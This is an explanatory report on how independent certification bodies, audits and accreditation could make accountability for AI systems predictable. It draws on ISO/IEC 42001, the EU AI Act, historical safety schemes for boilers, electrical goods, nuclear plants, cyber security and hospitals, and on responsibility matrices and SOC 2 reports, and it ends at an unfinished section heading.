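# Independent Certification Bodies and Accountability for AI Systems

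## What is an independent certification body, and what would it do for AI?

An independent certification body, or certifier, is an organisation that checks whether something meets a published set of requirements, called a standard, and issues a certificate if it does. A certifier may check a product, an organisation's procedures or a person's skills. In the United States, for example, independent certifiers check that products meet the energy-efficiency requirements for the ENERGY STAR label.

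Independent certification bodies have been proposed as a way to make accountability for AI predictable. The companies that build AI systems, the organisations that deploy them and the people who operate them would know in advance what each must do and what happens if they fail to do it. How much a certificate helps depends on who issued it and exactly what they checked, and the certification industry has precise terms for both.

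### Who writes, who checks, who enforces

The general term for this work is conformity assessment. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), an introduction from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the work into steps. First, someone states the requirements. Someone then examines the object by testing, inspection or audit, and someone decides from that evidence whether it meets the requirements. If it does, a written statement called an attestation follows. Repeated checks, called surveillance, then keep the statement valid.

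Different organisations take these steps. For example, a joint ISO and IEC committee published ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, in December 2023. CEPA, a policy institute, points out that ISO itself does not inspect companies or award certificates; private certifiers do. One of them is BSI, the British Standards Institution. Certifiers are in turn checked by accreditation bodies. BSI (2025) announced in November 2025 that the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) had accredited it to certify against ISO/IEC 42001, in addition to its accreditation by the Dutch equivalent. According to UKAS, accreditation confirms that a certifier has the competence, impartiality and consistency for the work. Accreditors recognise one another's work through an international association, Global ACI, which took over from two older bodies on 1 January 2026, as UKAS's *Global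 Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI* reports.

Only the state, and nobody in that chain, can fine a company or order a product off the market. For example, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires children's products to be tested by independent laboratories, and it backs the requirement with civil and criminal penalties, market surveillance and a recall system. A certifier can only refuse or withdraw a certificate.

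Certification also depends on how well the standard is written. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. If the standard covers the cord but not the heating element, even a careful certifier cannot assure buyers that the pot is electrically safe. For AI the gap may be wider. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of an international working group of academics, companies and auditors, found that draft AI standards dealt mostly with how organisations make decisions and gave little direction on what the decisions should achieve. The group wanted governments to set those objectives because it thought standards committees lacked the legitimacy to do so. It also warned that companies were already treating guidance documents as standards fit for certification, although most of the publishers had not intended them for that use.

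### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation

People who work on AI often use these words interchangeably, as Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, complains. They name different activities:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A test of what an AI model or system does | A laboratory puts a thousand medical questions to a chatbot and counts the errors |
| Audit | A systematic check of claims or practices against stated criteria | An auditor reads a company's complaints log to see whether staff investigated each one by the deadline in company policy |
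| Certification | An independent body's written statement that something meets a standard | BSI certifies a company's AI management against ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Accreditation | A higher body's formal recognition that a certifier is competent and impartial | UKAS accredits BSI to issue those certificates |

An evaluation or an audit can end with just a report. Certification adds a decision, and international rules make the certifier responsible for it. "Assurance" is the broader term for justified confidence in a claim and all the activities that produce it. The term comes from accounting. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by CDEI, a British government advisory body, uses the accountants' model of three parties: one responsible for the thing under examination, one who examines it, and one who relies on the conclusion.

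The trade also sorts checks by who performs them. A software firm performs a first-party check when it tests its own product, or when it hires an outside consultant to run an internal audit, because the consultant works under the firm's control. A hospital that tries out the product before buying it performs a second-party check, since it has an interest in using the product. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no such interest, and only a third party can certify. A supplier's own statement is called a declaration. Carnahan and Phelps note that declarations are common where a faulty product would do little harm, or where penalties and ways of removing it from the market already exist.

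AI researchers tend to distinguish second and third parties differently. Bogen defines a second-party reviewer as one who has a contract with the organisation under review. By that definition most certifiers are second parties, because international rules require them to sign an enforceable agreement with every client, and the client pays. The difference is substantive because ISO/IEC's definition is based on control and on interest in using the product, and a certifier can meet both criteria for independence while still depending on its clients for income.

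The rules for certifiers are meant to limit that dependence. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), the checklist India's accreditor uses to review applicants, reproduces them. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out their internal audits, whatever those audits are called. If a related company has advised a client on its management system, the recognised remedy is for the certifier to wait at least two years before certifying it. The rules don't change who pays the certifier, and that weakness has mattered in other industries.

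### Systems, products and people

A management system certificate covers how an organisation runs part of its business: who is responsible, how staff assess risks, what they record and how they respond when something goes wrong. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are an example. A product certificate, such as ENERGY STAR certification, covers the product itself. A certificate for a person attests to their competence, usually after an examination. For example, the US National Registry of Food Safety Professionals offers one for workers in food plants and warehouses. Certifiers follow separate rules for each type of certificate.

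The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group found that people often mistake management-system certificates for product certificates. This mistake is easy to make with AI. A software company may have an excellent procedure for assessing risk and still ship a system that gets a particular kind of case wrong. CEPA points out that OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate. The working group wanted joint certificates covering both the organisation and the specific system, since some laws were likely to set requirements for the system.

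### The life of a certificate

*Annex VII* of the EU's AI Act sets out a procedure for certifying a single AI system. The procedure has been enacted, but practice is not yet settled because the EU has postponed some of the Act's most demanding obligations for high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028.

The developer applies to a notified body, a certifier that an EU member state has designated to assess products under EU law. The developer must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, so it cannot try several at once and choose the most favourable result. It submits the system's technical documentation with the application and describes its procedures for design, development and testing. These documents help define the certificate's scope, meaning the part of the product or organisation, the version and the conditions of use that it will cover.

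Assessors then examine the documentation. Where the task calls for it, they get full access to the developer's training and test data. They can demand more evidence or further tests, and if the developer's tests do not satisfy them, they must run adequate ones themselves. The notified body can get access to the trained model, including its parameters (the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour), only by making a reasoned request after every other reasonable means has proved insufficient.

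The notified body sends the developer its decision and the reasons for it. If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system and states the conclusions of the examination and any conditions on the certificate's validity. If the system doesn't meet them, the notified body must refuse the certificate and explain why in detail. If the system fails because of its training data, the developer must retrain it before applying again.

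After that, the developer must report any change that could affect compliance or the system's intended purpose, and the notified body decides whether to supplement the certificate or require a new assessment. It also audits the developer periodically, with access to the premises where the system is designed and tested, and may test the system again. Under *Article 44* of the Act, a certificate lasts at most five years for AI in products that EU safety law already covers and four years for the Act's own list of high-risk uses. Both periods can be extended. If the system stops meeting the requirements and the developer does not fix the problem, the notified body can restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, though the developer can appeal.

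A management-system certificate runs on a three-year cycle and rests mainly on audits. NABCB's checklist prescribes a two-stage initial audit, surveillance audits in the first and second years, and a full recertification audit in the third. *Description of the certification process* (2026), from the German certifier TÜV NORD, gives the same sequence of initial certification, surveillance and recertification for quality, environmental and energy management. Before an AI audit begins, the client must declare any records, source code or data it considers too sensitive to show. The certifier then judges whether it can do the audit without them. If it cannot, the audit does not go ahead until the two sides agree on access. The rules also state that a management-system audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

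### Four questions, and why AI makes them hard

Accountability for a harm requires settling who answers, for what, to whom, and with what consequence. It is predictable when the people concerned know these things before any harm occurs. If a court settles them only after years of argument, the losing party is held accountable and has to pay, but nobody could have planned around the outcome. An American toymaker, by contrast, knows in advance which tests its product must pass, which agency will act against it if the product fails, and that a recall or a penalty may follow.

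AI companies and their customers seldom have that kind of knowledge, partly because several firms are involved. A company that sells an AI product has often built it on a model that another company trained with no particular product in mind. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group found no agreed map of who is responsible for what along this chain, or of whom an auditor should approach to verify a given claim. The group pointed to cloud computing, where two NIST documents from 2011 gave buyers, sellers and certifiers a common description of the roles, and thought AI needed something similar for contracts and eventually for the courts. CDEI had earlier attributed part of the difficulty to the technology itself, because a system that acts with some autonomy makes it harder to hold an individual responsible for a harm, and complexity can hide the link between an output and its cause.

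In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders cannot judge the most capable AI systems from public information, because many of the details that matter for safety are secret, often for good reason, and take expertise to interpret. Developers that let outside assessors in usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developers can influence what the assessors examine and publish. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to have deep access to non-public material, as financial auditors do. This would help with the question "for what?", since someone independent would at least know what the developer had promised and done.

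The most capable models are also general-purpose. A certifier can test a kettle against its one job, but the same language model may draft contracts in one office and sort patients in another, and test results from the first use do little to predict how it will perform in the second. No one can define failure until the use is specified, often by someone other than the company that trained the model.

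A certifier could clearly help settle who must do what, because a standard and a scope put duties in writing in advance. It is less clear how much a certifier could contribute to consequences. According to ISO/IEC's glossary, the assurance a certificate conveys does not "of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". Apart from loss of the certificate, any consequence has to come from a law, a contract, an insurer or a buyer who cares.

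An invented case illustrates the difficulty. A model developer sells access to a general-purpose language model. A software firm uses the model to build a triage assistant, a program that reads a description of a patient's symptoms and suggests how urgently the patient needs a doctor. Both companies count as developers (the EU's term is "provider"). A hospital, the deployer, buys the assistant for its emergency department. One night a nurse, the user, enters the symptoms of a man with pain in his jaw and upper abdomen. The assistant suggests a low priority, and the nurse accepts it. The man, who is having a heart attack, waits two hours and survives with permanent heart damage.

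The model developer had updated its model the week before. The software firm had tested the assistant thoroughly, but with the earlier version of the model. The hospital had introduced the assistant to cope with a shortage of senior staff at night, and the nurse had seen a priority level on the screen with no reasons beside it. Each of the four can blame one of the others. The patient has dealt only with the hospital. He has no contract with either company and cannot see the test results they hold.

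## Did independent certification make other industries safer?

Nobody can know whether a certifier would have caught the fault in the hospital's triage assistant. The closest evidence comes from industries where outsiders have checked safety for decades. Several of them became much safer after the checks began, but over the same years materials improved, laws became stricter and operators gained experience. Few researchers have managed to separate the effect of certification from other causes. Certifiers have also approved dangerous products, including the Boeing 737 MAX airliner.

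### Steam boilers

In the 1850s, American steam boilers exploded at a rate of almost one every four days, according to Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*. The worst boiler disaster in history killed more than 1,800 people on the Mississippi steamer Sultana in 1865. Factory owners tended to regard explosions as acts of God and expected to lose a worker or two.

Members of a discussion group called the Polytechnic Club thought otherwise, and proposed selling inspection and insurance together. Owners who wanted insurance would have to admit an inspector, and the insurer would need to send a good one because it would pay for any boiler he wrongly passed. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened on that plan in 1866, according to its present owner, Munich Re, and boiler owners signed up voluntarily.

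Public rules followed about forty years later. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) assembled a five-person board after a boiler accident in 1906, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. The board drafted a short set of rules that limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch and gave guidelines for plugs and rivets, and the Massachusetts legislature endorsed them. The first full ASME code came out in 1914, over the protests of manufacturers who disliked the pressure limits and railway managers who wanted different inspection requirements. Hartford contributed to the original code, and engineers in more than 100 countries now use the code, according to Operations Engineer's *HSB honoured by ASME for 100 years of boiler safety* (2014).

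A good test of Hartford's inspections would compare explosion rates for insured and uninsured boilers of the same age and pressure. The company's early figures are much less complete. In April 1869, Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* printed the company's report that one of the 2,500 boilers in its care, in Providence, had suffered slight damage that month. An inspector went there at once, and the company paid for the repair.

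That month's record is good, but owners who bought insurance may have looked after their boilers better than those who did not, and insurers could turn bad boilers away. Over the following decades, steelmakers also produced stronger plate, welds replaced rivets, and electric motors replaced steam engines in factories. Inspection very probably saved lives, but how many is unknown. The number is even harder to estimate because the ASME code helped to spread the better designs.

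### Electrical goods

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began with a similar worry about fire. William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspected the installations at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, which ran without a major electrical fire. He founded the laboratory the next year, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. In the first year, he and a staff of two completed 75 tests on sockets, switches, wires and materials that manufacturers described as fireproof. *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*, a company history, dates the first published list of approved devices to 1898. In 1901 the laboratory took a new sponsor, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, whose member companies paid out when buildings burned.

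The same insurers helped define "safe". By the 1890s the United States had more than five competing electrical standards, which caused serious problems for manufacturers and electricians, according to Professional Aviation Safety Specialists, a trade union. A joint conference of national organisations sent a common draft to more than 1,200 interested parties, and the insurers' board replaced its own standards with the result, which became the National Electrical Code of 1897.

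No general law required manufacturers to send their products to UL, but it became difficult to sell them without its mark. States and cities wrote the electrical code into their building rules, and local inspectors came to rely on a recognised laboratory's mark when approving installations. Federal workplace rules now require many kinds of electrical equipment to be certified by an approved laboratory. Large retailers often require a mark too, because customers can sue them over faulty products. A manufacturer can use one of UL's competitors instead, but it needs a mark from some laboratory to sell widely in the United States.

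By 1923 more than 6 million fire extinguishers carried the UL mark, and it now goes on more than 22 billion products a year, according to UL. These figures don't measure how many fires the mark prevented, which is hard to estimate because the mark is now so common that ordinary shops sell few comparable products without it. Circuit breakers, better insulation and trained electricians would have reduced fires anyway, although the electrical code and UL helped make some of those improvements standard.

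### Nuclear power plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence", and American utilities responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO is an imperfect example of a certifier because utility executives fill its board and it gives each plant a confidential rating instead of a public certificate.

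INPO's main tool is the peer review, in which its own experts and engineers from other utilities examine how a plant's staff run it. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports how Jim Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, described the system in 2010 to the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. He said that every reactor was reviewed about every two years and that some 13,000 experts had taken part. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants down, or to delay starting them, until they had fixed specific safety problems.

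INPO did this without legal power. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that INPO issued no regulations and worked through peer pressure. Much of that pressure falls on chief executives. According to Claims Journal (2010), they must attend the meeting where INPO discusses its plant evaluations, and those with poor results have to explain themselves to the others. Some members resisted in the first five years, and INPO gained authority as a result. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, INPO can take a complaint up to a company's board, and its pressure has led to changes of leadership.

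Insurers and the regulator give utilities further reasons to heed their peers. INPO sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored insurer that covers plant damage and the cost of replacement power, and a plant's rating affects its premiums. American law also makes reactor owners share the cost of a large accident at any one plant. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that this made the utilities one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can impose fines, and its inspectors at each plant read INPO's reports.

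Ellis testified that a typical reactor in the 1980s produced about 63% of its maximum possible output in a year, compared with about 91% in 2010. The average reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell by a factor of six.

INPO cannot take all the credit. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, gives most of it to the utilities' staff and some to other industry bodies. Utilities also had a commercial reason to improve, since they earn more when their reactors run for longer. Output is only an indirect sign of safety. The main concern is serious accidents, which are so rare that even forty years without one is weak evidence for any single cause.

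GAO's report also shows the risk of relying on checks of management. In the mid-1980s equipment failures and operators' mistakes disabled the feedwater system at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. NRC inspectors had examined the plant in the summer of 1984, but their programme concentrated on management controls, and they did not detect the potential for such extensive failures. The NRC then switched to inspections that started with the hardware and traced any fault back to the management that had allowed it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate leaves the same gap because it covers management.

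Secrecy can also keep the public from learning about safety problems. INPO's officials told GAO that publication would make utilities defensive and less candid, which is plausible. But on about 12 occasions in two years, the NRC chose not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless.

Whether other industries can copy INPO depends on how much their members' successes and failures affect one another. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the oil spill commission noted that American reactors stood on only 66 sites and belonged to only 26 utilities, and thought such differences would complicate an oil industry version. The arrangement is now under strain in the nuclear industry too. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, found that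 only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. One of the others said it was too early to commit. The NRC's chair has also defended a plan to reduce plant inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture.

### Computer security

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations against common, unsophisticated attacks from the internet. The standard requires firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire, a board member signs the answers, and a certifier reviews them. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, the certifier also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year.

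Customers, above all the government, make firms apply for Cyber Essentials certificates. Some central government contracts require a certificate, and 35% of the users surveyed for Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) gave government contracts as their main reason for first getting one. Firms without such customers have mostly not applied. About 31,000 organisations held a certificate in early 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a British government unit formerly called CDEI, had seen this pattern before. It suggested in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) that the least interested firms may need rules imposed from above.

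NCSC (2022), the government's National Cyber Security Centre, reported that small and medium-sized firms certified under Cyber Essentials were 60% less likely to claim on cyber insurance. A year later it reported that organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer claims than uncertified organisations with the same insurance policy, and NCSC (2024) reported 92% fewer. Clark cited the 92% figure in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech she gave as cyber security minister. On whether the scheme improves security, she said "we can now prove that it does".

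The claims data do not prove that certification made firms safer. Comparing firms with the same insurance policy removes one difference between the two groups, but firms that choose to get certified may already be more likely to install updates. Pye Tait Consulting raise this possibility, reporting that most users thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the five controls anyway. Claims also undercount attacks, since a firm cannot claim for an intrusion it never notices.

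Other evidence that the controls work comes from a 2015 evaluation by Such and colleagues, cited by Pye Tait Consulting. It found that the controls dealt with 99% of the internet-based weaknesses it examined, and that none were dealt with without the controls. That result doesn't depend on which firms choose certification. It shows what the controls can do when a firm applies them properly, but a self-assessment questionnaire is a weak way to check that a firm has done so.

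The evidence that certification reduces incidents through suppliers is weaker. Clark also said that organisations have fewer of these incidents when they require certificates from their suppliers. But in the evaluation published the same day, only 8% of the users who answered had noticed any such reduction, while 35% had not and 57% could not tell.

Pye Tait Consulting's survey also included 53 organisations that held a certificate for ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, but had no Cyber Essentials certificate. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five basic controls. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but the finding fits the lesson of Davis-Besse.

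### Hospitals

American hospitals use "accreditation" to mean what other industries would call certification, in which a private body inspects the hospital and vouches for it. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays only hospitals that have either this accreditation or a satisfactory inspection by a state agency. About three quarters choose to pay a private body for accreditation. The largest such body is the Joint Commission, which associations of doctors and hospitals founded in 1951.

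*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2018) compared patient outcomes at 3,337 hospitals accredited by private bodies with those at 1,063 hospitals inspected by state agencies. The study used Medicare records of 4,242,684 admissions for 15 common medical conditions and six types of surgery, and adjusted for the patients' age and illnesses and for each hospital's size, location and type.

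| Outcome | Privately accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Died within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmitted within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmitted within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation had no association with lower mortality. The first row shows a gap of 0.4 percentage points, or four deaths in every 1,000 patients, which would matter a great deal if accreditation caused it. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the two groups were alike (P=0.03), and many studies would accept that as significant. But Lam and colleagues had set a stricter limit of 1.25% in advance, because each of their four main comparisons could produce a misleading result by chance.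 Only the difference in medical readmissions met that limit.

The study also cannot establish cause, because the two groups of hospitals differed. Most of the state-inspected hospitals were rural, and about 93% had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 34% of those accredited by the Joint Commission. Lam and colleagues suspected that any remaining bias favoured accreditation, because hospitals with more money are more likely to seek it. Private inspection did little better than public inspection, but without a group of uninspected hospitals, the study cannot measure how much good either does.

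One explanation from Lam and colleagues is that inspectors look mainly at staffing, policies and procedures, and less at whether patients recover. In *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, Pellegrini (2019) objected on this basis, arguing that researchers should judge accreditation by the outcomes it aims to improve. That would test the inspectors more fairly, but patients choosing a hospital would still want to know about deaths.

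Unannounced visits give better evidence about cause, because hospitals cannot choose when they happen. In *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, Barnett and colleagues compared Medicare admissions at 1,984 hospitals during the weeks of Joint Commission visits with admissions in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each visit. Mortality fell among patients admitted during a visit, then returned to its usual level. The visits seem to have made staff more careful for about as long as the inspectors were there.

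Research on hospital accreditation has produced mixed results. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen found a benefit, five found none, and none found overall harm, but the studies that found lower mortality covered only two accreditation schemes, the Joint Commission's and Denmark's. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* reports no significant overall gain in effectiveness, efficiency or safety, and a possible but unexplained rise in deaths.

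A hospital's choice of accreditor appears to matter little for patient safety. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, a 2026 comparison of the Joint Commission with its competitor DNV, found a statistically significant difference on one of 24 measures, about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual 5% significance threshold.

### What the successes share, and how much of it AI has

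With boilers, electrical goods, reactors and basic computer security, people can measure the hazard, somebody counts the failures, and some party loses money when the certifier is wrong. Hospitals also have measurable hazards and counted failures, but the body that accredited a hospital loses little when patients die there.

| Industry | Hazard | Where failures show up | Who pays if the certifier is wrong |
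|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | Explosion | Insurance claims | The insurer, which is also the certifier |
| Electrical goods | Fire and shock | Fire insurers' claims | The fire insurers, once the laboratory's sponsors |
| Nuclear plants | Shutdowns, radiation doses, accidents | Reports to the regulator | The utilities and their joint insurer |
| Basic computer security | Common internet attacks | Insurance claims | The insurer |
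| Hospitals | Deaths and readmissions | Medicare records | Mostly the hospital and its liability insurer |

Five cases cannot establish that the factor in the last column explains why some schemes succeeded, especially when the evidence of success is so thin for boilers and electrical goods. But the reasoning behind it is strong. Hartford's managers would see the results of careless inspection in their own accounts, and had good reason to replace the inspector. A certifier that depends on its clients' fees would not see those results in its accounts, and may lose business by being strict.

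AI meets the first condition in some uses. A hospital could compare the priority level its triage assistant suggests for each patient with the eventual diagnosis, and a certifier could set a limit on missed heart attacks. Other harms are much harder to define. The risks that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover include addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm, which nobody can measure the way a gauge measures pressure. A poor measure can also do damage if developers learn to satisfy it without making the system safer.

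AI mostly doesn't meet the second condition. A boiler explosion is obvious, but the man with the heart attack looked like one more patient with a long wait. Unless the hospital follows up with patients the assistant ranked as low priority, it may never learn that the suggestion was wrong. Reactor operators must report shutdowns and other significant events to the NRC, and Medicare records deaths whether or not anyone suspects a mistake. No comparable record covers AI's many uses and shows how often people used each system, so nobody can calculate an industry-wide failure rate. The prospects are best in fields that already keep good records, such as medicine and insurance, provided those records show when AI was involved.

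AI is furthest from meeting the third condition. Developers commonly pay for their own assessments, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to fund them. They also report that insurers have asked governments to settle whether policies may exclude AI risks. Such exclusions would remove the party that kept boiler inspectors honest, although a few insurers have begun to sell cover for AI. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit warned of a "race to the bottom" in which low-quality certificates undermine trust in good ones.

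The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, may have reason to copy INPO because they are few and a disaster at one would damage them all. But utilities need the government's permission to run a reactor, while AI developers can generally release a model without a licence. Some reactor start-ups have also stayed out of INPO, which shows that newcomers may not feel bound by a shared reputation they did little to build.

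## How can certification divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users?

In the hospital case, each of the four parties could blame another partly because nobody had written down who should do what. The software firm may have expected the model developer to warn it of updates, while the developer expected the firm to watch for them. A certifier can require the parties to record these duties and check whether each party performs its own, but it takes a contract, a statute or a court to make a party accept a duty or pay for neglecting it.

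Payment-card companies, accountants, certifiers of industrial equipment and the EU have each developed ways to divide duties between a supplier and its customers.

### Responsibility matrices

A responsibility matrix is a table that lists duties and who must perform each one. Shops use these tables to divide security work with outside suppliers, such as payment processors and cloud hosts. The security rules come from a council that five card companies, including Visa and MasterCard, founded in 2006. The card companies and the banks that handle shops' payments enforce the rules through their contracts.

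The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) requires a shop to record which security requirements each supplier meets, which the shop meets itself and which they share. Suppliers must provide this information on request. The council warns that without a shared understanding of these responsibilities, each side will inevitably assume that the other is handling some requirement, and it may go unmet.

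The council recommends a matrix for this record but does not require one. The sample in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Third-Party Security Assurance* (2014) has a row for each requirement, such as reviewing firewall rules at least every six months. Three columns show whether the supplier, the customer or both are responsible. Other columns set out what each side covers, and how and when the supplier will prove it has done its part. That detail matters most for shared duties. For example, if a cloud host and its customer must both scan for weaknesses, they need to agree which internet addresses each will scan.

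The matrix divides the work, but the shop still answers to the card companies for all of it. If a shop hires a firm to manage its firewalls and the firm cannot show that it meets the firewall requirements, the shop fails those requirements in its own assessment. Even a shop that outsources all its payment processing must check at least once a year that the processor still complies, according to the PCI Security Standards Council. A supplier that subcontracts must monitor its subcontractors in the same way.

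This gives shops a strong reason to check their suppliers but little power to do so. JD Supra's *New Guidance for Merchants* lists obstacles shops met, including suppliers that refused to be audited or to compensate shops if the supplier allowed unauthorised access to card data. A hospital negotiating with a large AI company could expect similar refusals.

A responsibility matrix also does not replace a contract. PCI DSS requires suppliers to acknowledge their responsibility in a written agreement, and a matrix outside that agreement does not meet this requirement. The *PCI DSS 3.2.1 Service Provider Responsibility Matrix* (2022), which the telecoms company Allstream gives its customers, incorporates the terms of Allstream's service contract and states that customers keep "ultimate responsibility" for their own compliance. Both provisions are outside the rows of the table, so a customer who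 read only the rows would miss them.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, proposed a matrix for AI as part of a method for outside assessors. The rows are six groups of people:

- leaders, who set the organisation's goals
- designers, who turn those goals into a technical problem
- developers, who prepare data and train models
- deployers, who test the system and fit it into existing work
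- end-users, who act on its output
- communities that the system affects

The columns are the stages of the system's life, from deciding what it is for, through data, modelling and testing, to deployment and monitoring. Each cell records how much responsibility a group has at that stage. The groups are roles, often within one organisation, so a "deployer" here may be an engineer at the company that built the system.

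Kim and colleagues left the matrix's cells blank because the answers depend on the system, although they expected some answers, such as developers' responsibility for modelling, to be similar in many cases. The matrix helps an assessor decide whom to question closely about each stage. The assessor then grades the system from "lagging" to "industry-leading" against descriptions of good practice. Unlike the payment-card sample, the matrix has no column for evidence, which the assessor gathers separately.

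The researchers tried the method on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had already abandoned it. The other, still in testing at a public agency, allocated housing assistance. Interviews with 11 people revealed problems that a test of the model alone would have missed. Executives at the private firm had pushed for the document tool partly to show that the business was doing something with AI. The tool's team had not adequately consulted the people meant to use it, and it was poorly received. At the agency, one user wanted to know how the model affected people later on but had no way to find out.

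The trials also showed that the matrix can be hard to fill in. Four of the 11 people had played more than one role. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and stages of development overlapped or repeated.

Kim and colleagues then presented the method to six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. Most found it comprehensive and usable. Three suggested changes for companies that use another firm's model, such as adding a role for "integrators". One of these three also thought the method was less suitable for general-purpose AI. Both criticisms apply to the hospital's assistant. Another expert could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance.

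This is early evidence that the questions are useful. The researchers ran both trials themselves, interviewed nobody from the affected communities, and did not collect the systems' data or performance results. Nobody has yet tested whether filling in the matrix prevents failures.

### SOC 2 reports

Accountants can test whether a supplier does its share of the work. A SOC 2 report gives an auditor's opinion, not a certificate, on a supplier's controls, meaning safeguards such as backups and limits on who can see data. *2018 SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2025), from AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, sets out how suppliers should describe their systems for these audits. The report is restricted to readers who know the system well enough to interpret it, such as customers and regulators, according to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022),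 an appendix to a witness's written statement on the US Department of Labor's website. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period.

A supplier's controls often work only if its customers do their part. A cloud company can require passwords, for example, but it relies on each customer to report that an employee has left and should lose access. SOC 2 reports therefore list "complementary user entity controls", which Linford & Co, an audit firm, describes as the customer's responsibility. The report on ANS (2024), a British cloud company, treats both these controls and ANS's own as necessary for the company to keep its commitments. A customer that ignores the list cannot safely rely on the auditor's opinion.

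Suppliers also depend on subcontractors. A supplier's management can choose to include a subcontractor's relevant controls in its report (the inclusive method) or leave them out (the carve-out method). Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains that a carve-out report must still describe the subcontractor's services and the types of controls it is expected to have.

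ANS uses Microsoft Azure for hosting. Its report lists the types of controls it assumes Azure has but does not disclose the actual ones. In the report on Fragment (2025), a software company, the auditor states that it did not evaluate the subcontractor's controls. The auditor's opinion on a platform run by METR, which evaluates AI models, likewise depends on a subcontractor having applied the assumed controls (*2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report*, 2025).

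A careful customer would obtain the subcontractor's own report and check that it covers those assumptions. That report may contain another carve-out and another list of customer controls, some of which the supplier must perform as the subcontractor's customer. In a long chain, every report could list the same control as somebody else's responsibility.

Accountants also offer a report that closes this gap. In a SOC for Cybersecurity examination, according to the comparison of SOC examinations, an organisation's management is responsible for every control in its security programme, even those that another company performs. An AI standard could adopt the same rule, making the software firm responsible for the model inside its triage assistant. To meet that responsibility, the firm would need enough access to the model developer's evidence, which a small firm might struggle to obtain.

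None of these reports can establish whether the assistant ranks patients correctly, because their criteria cover data handling and security. Some AI companies pair SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents.

### Conditions of use

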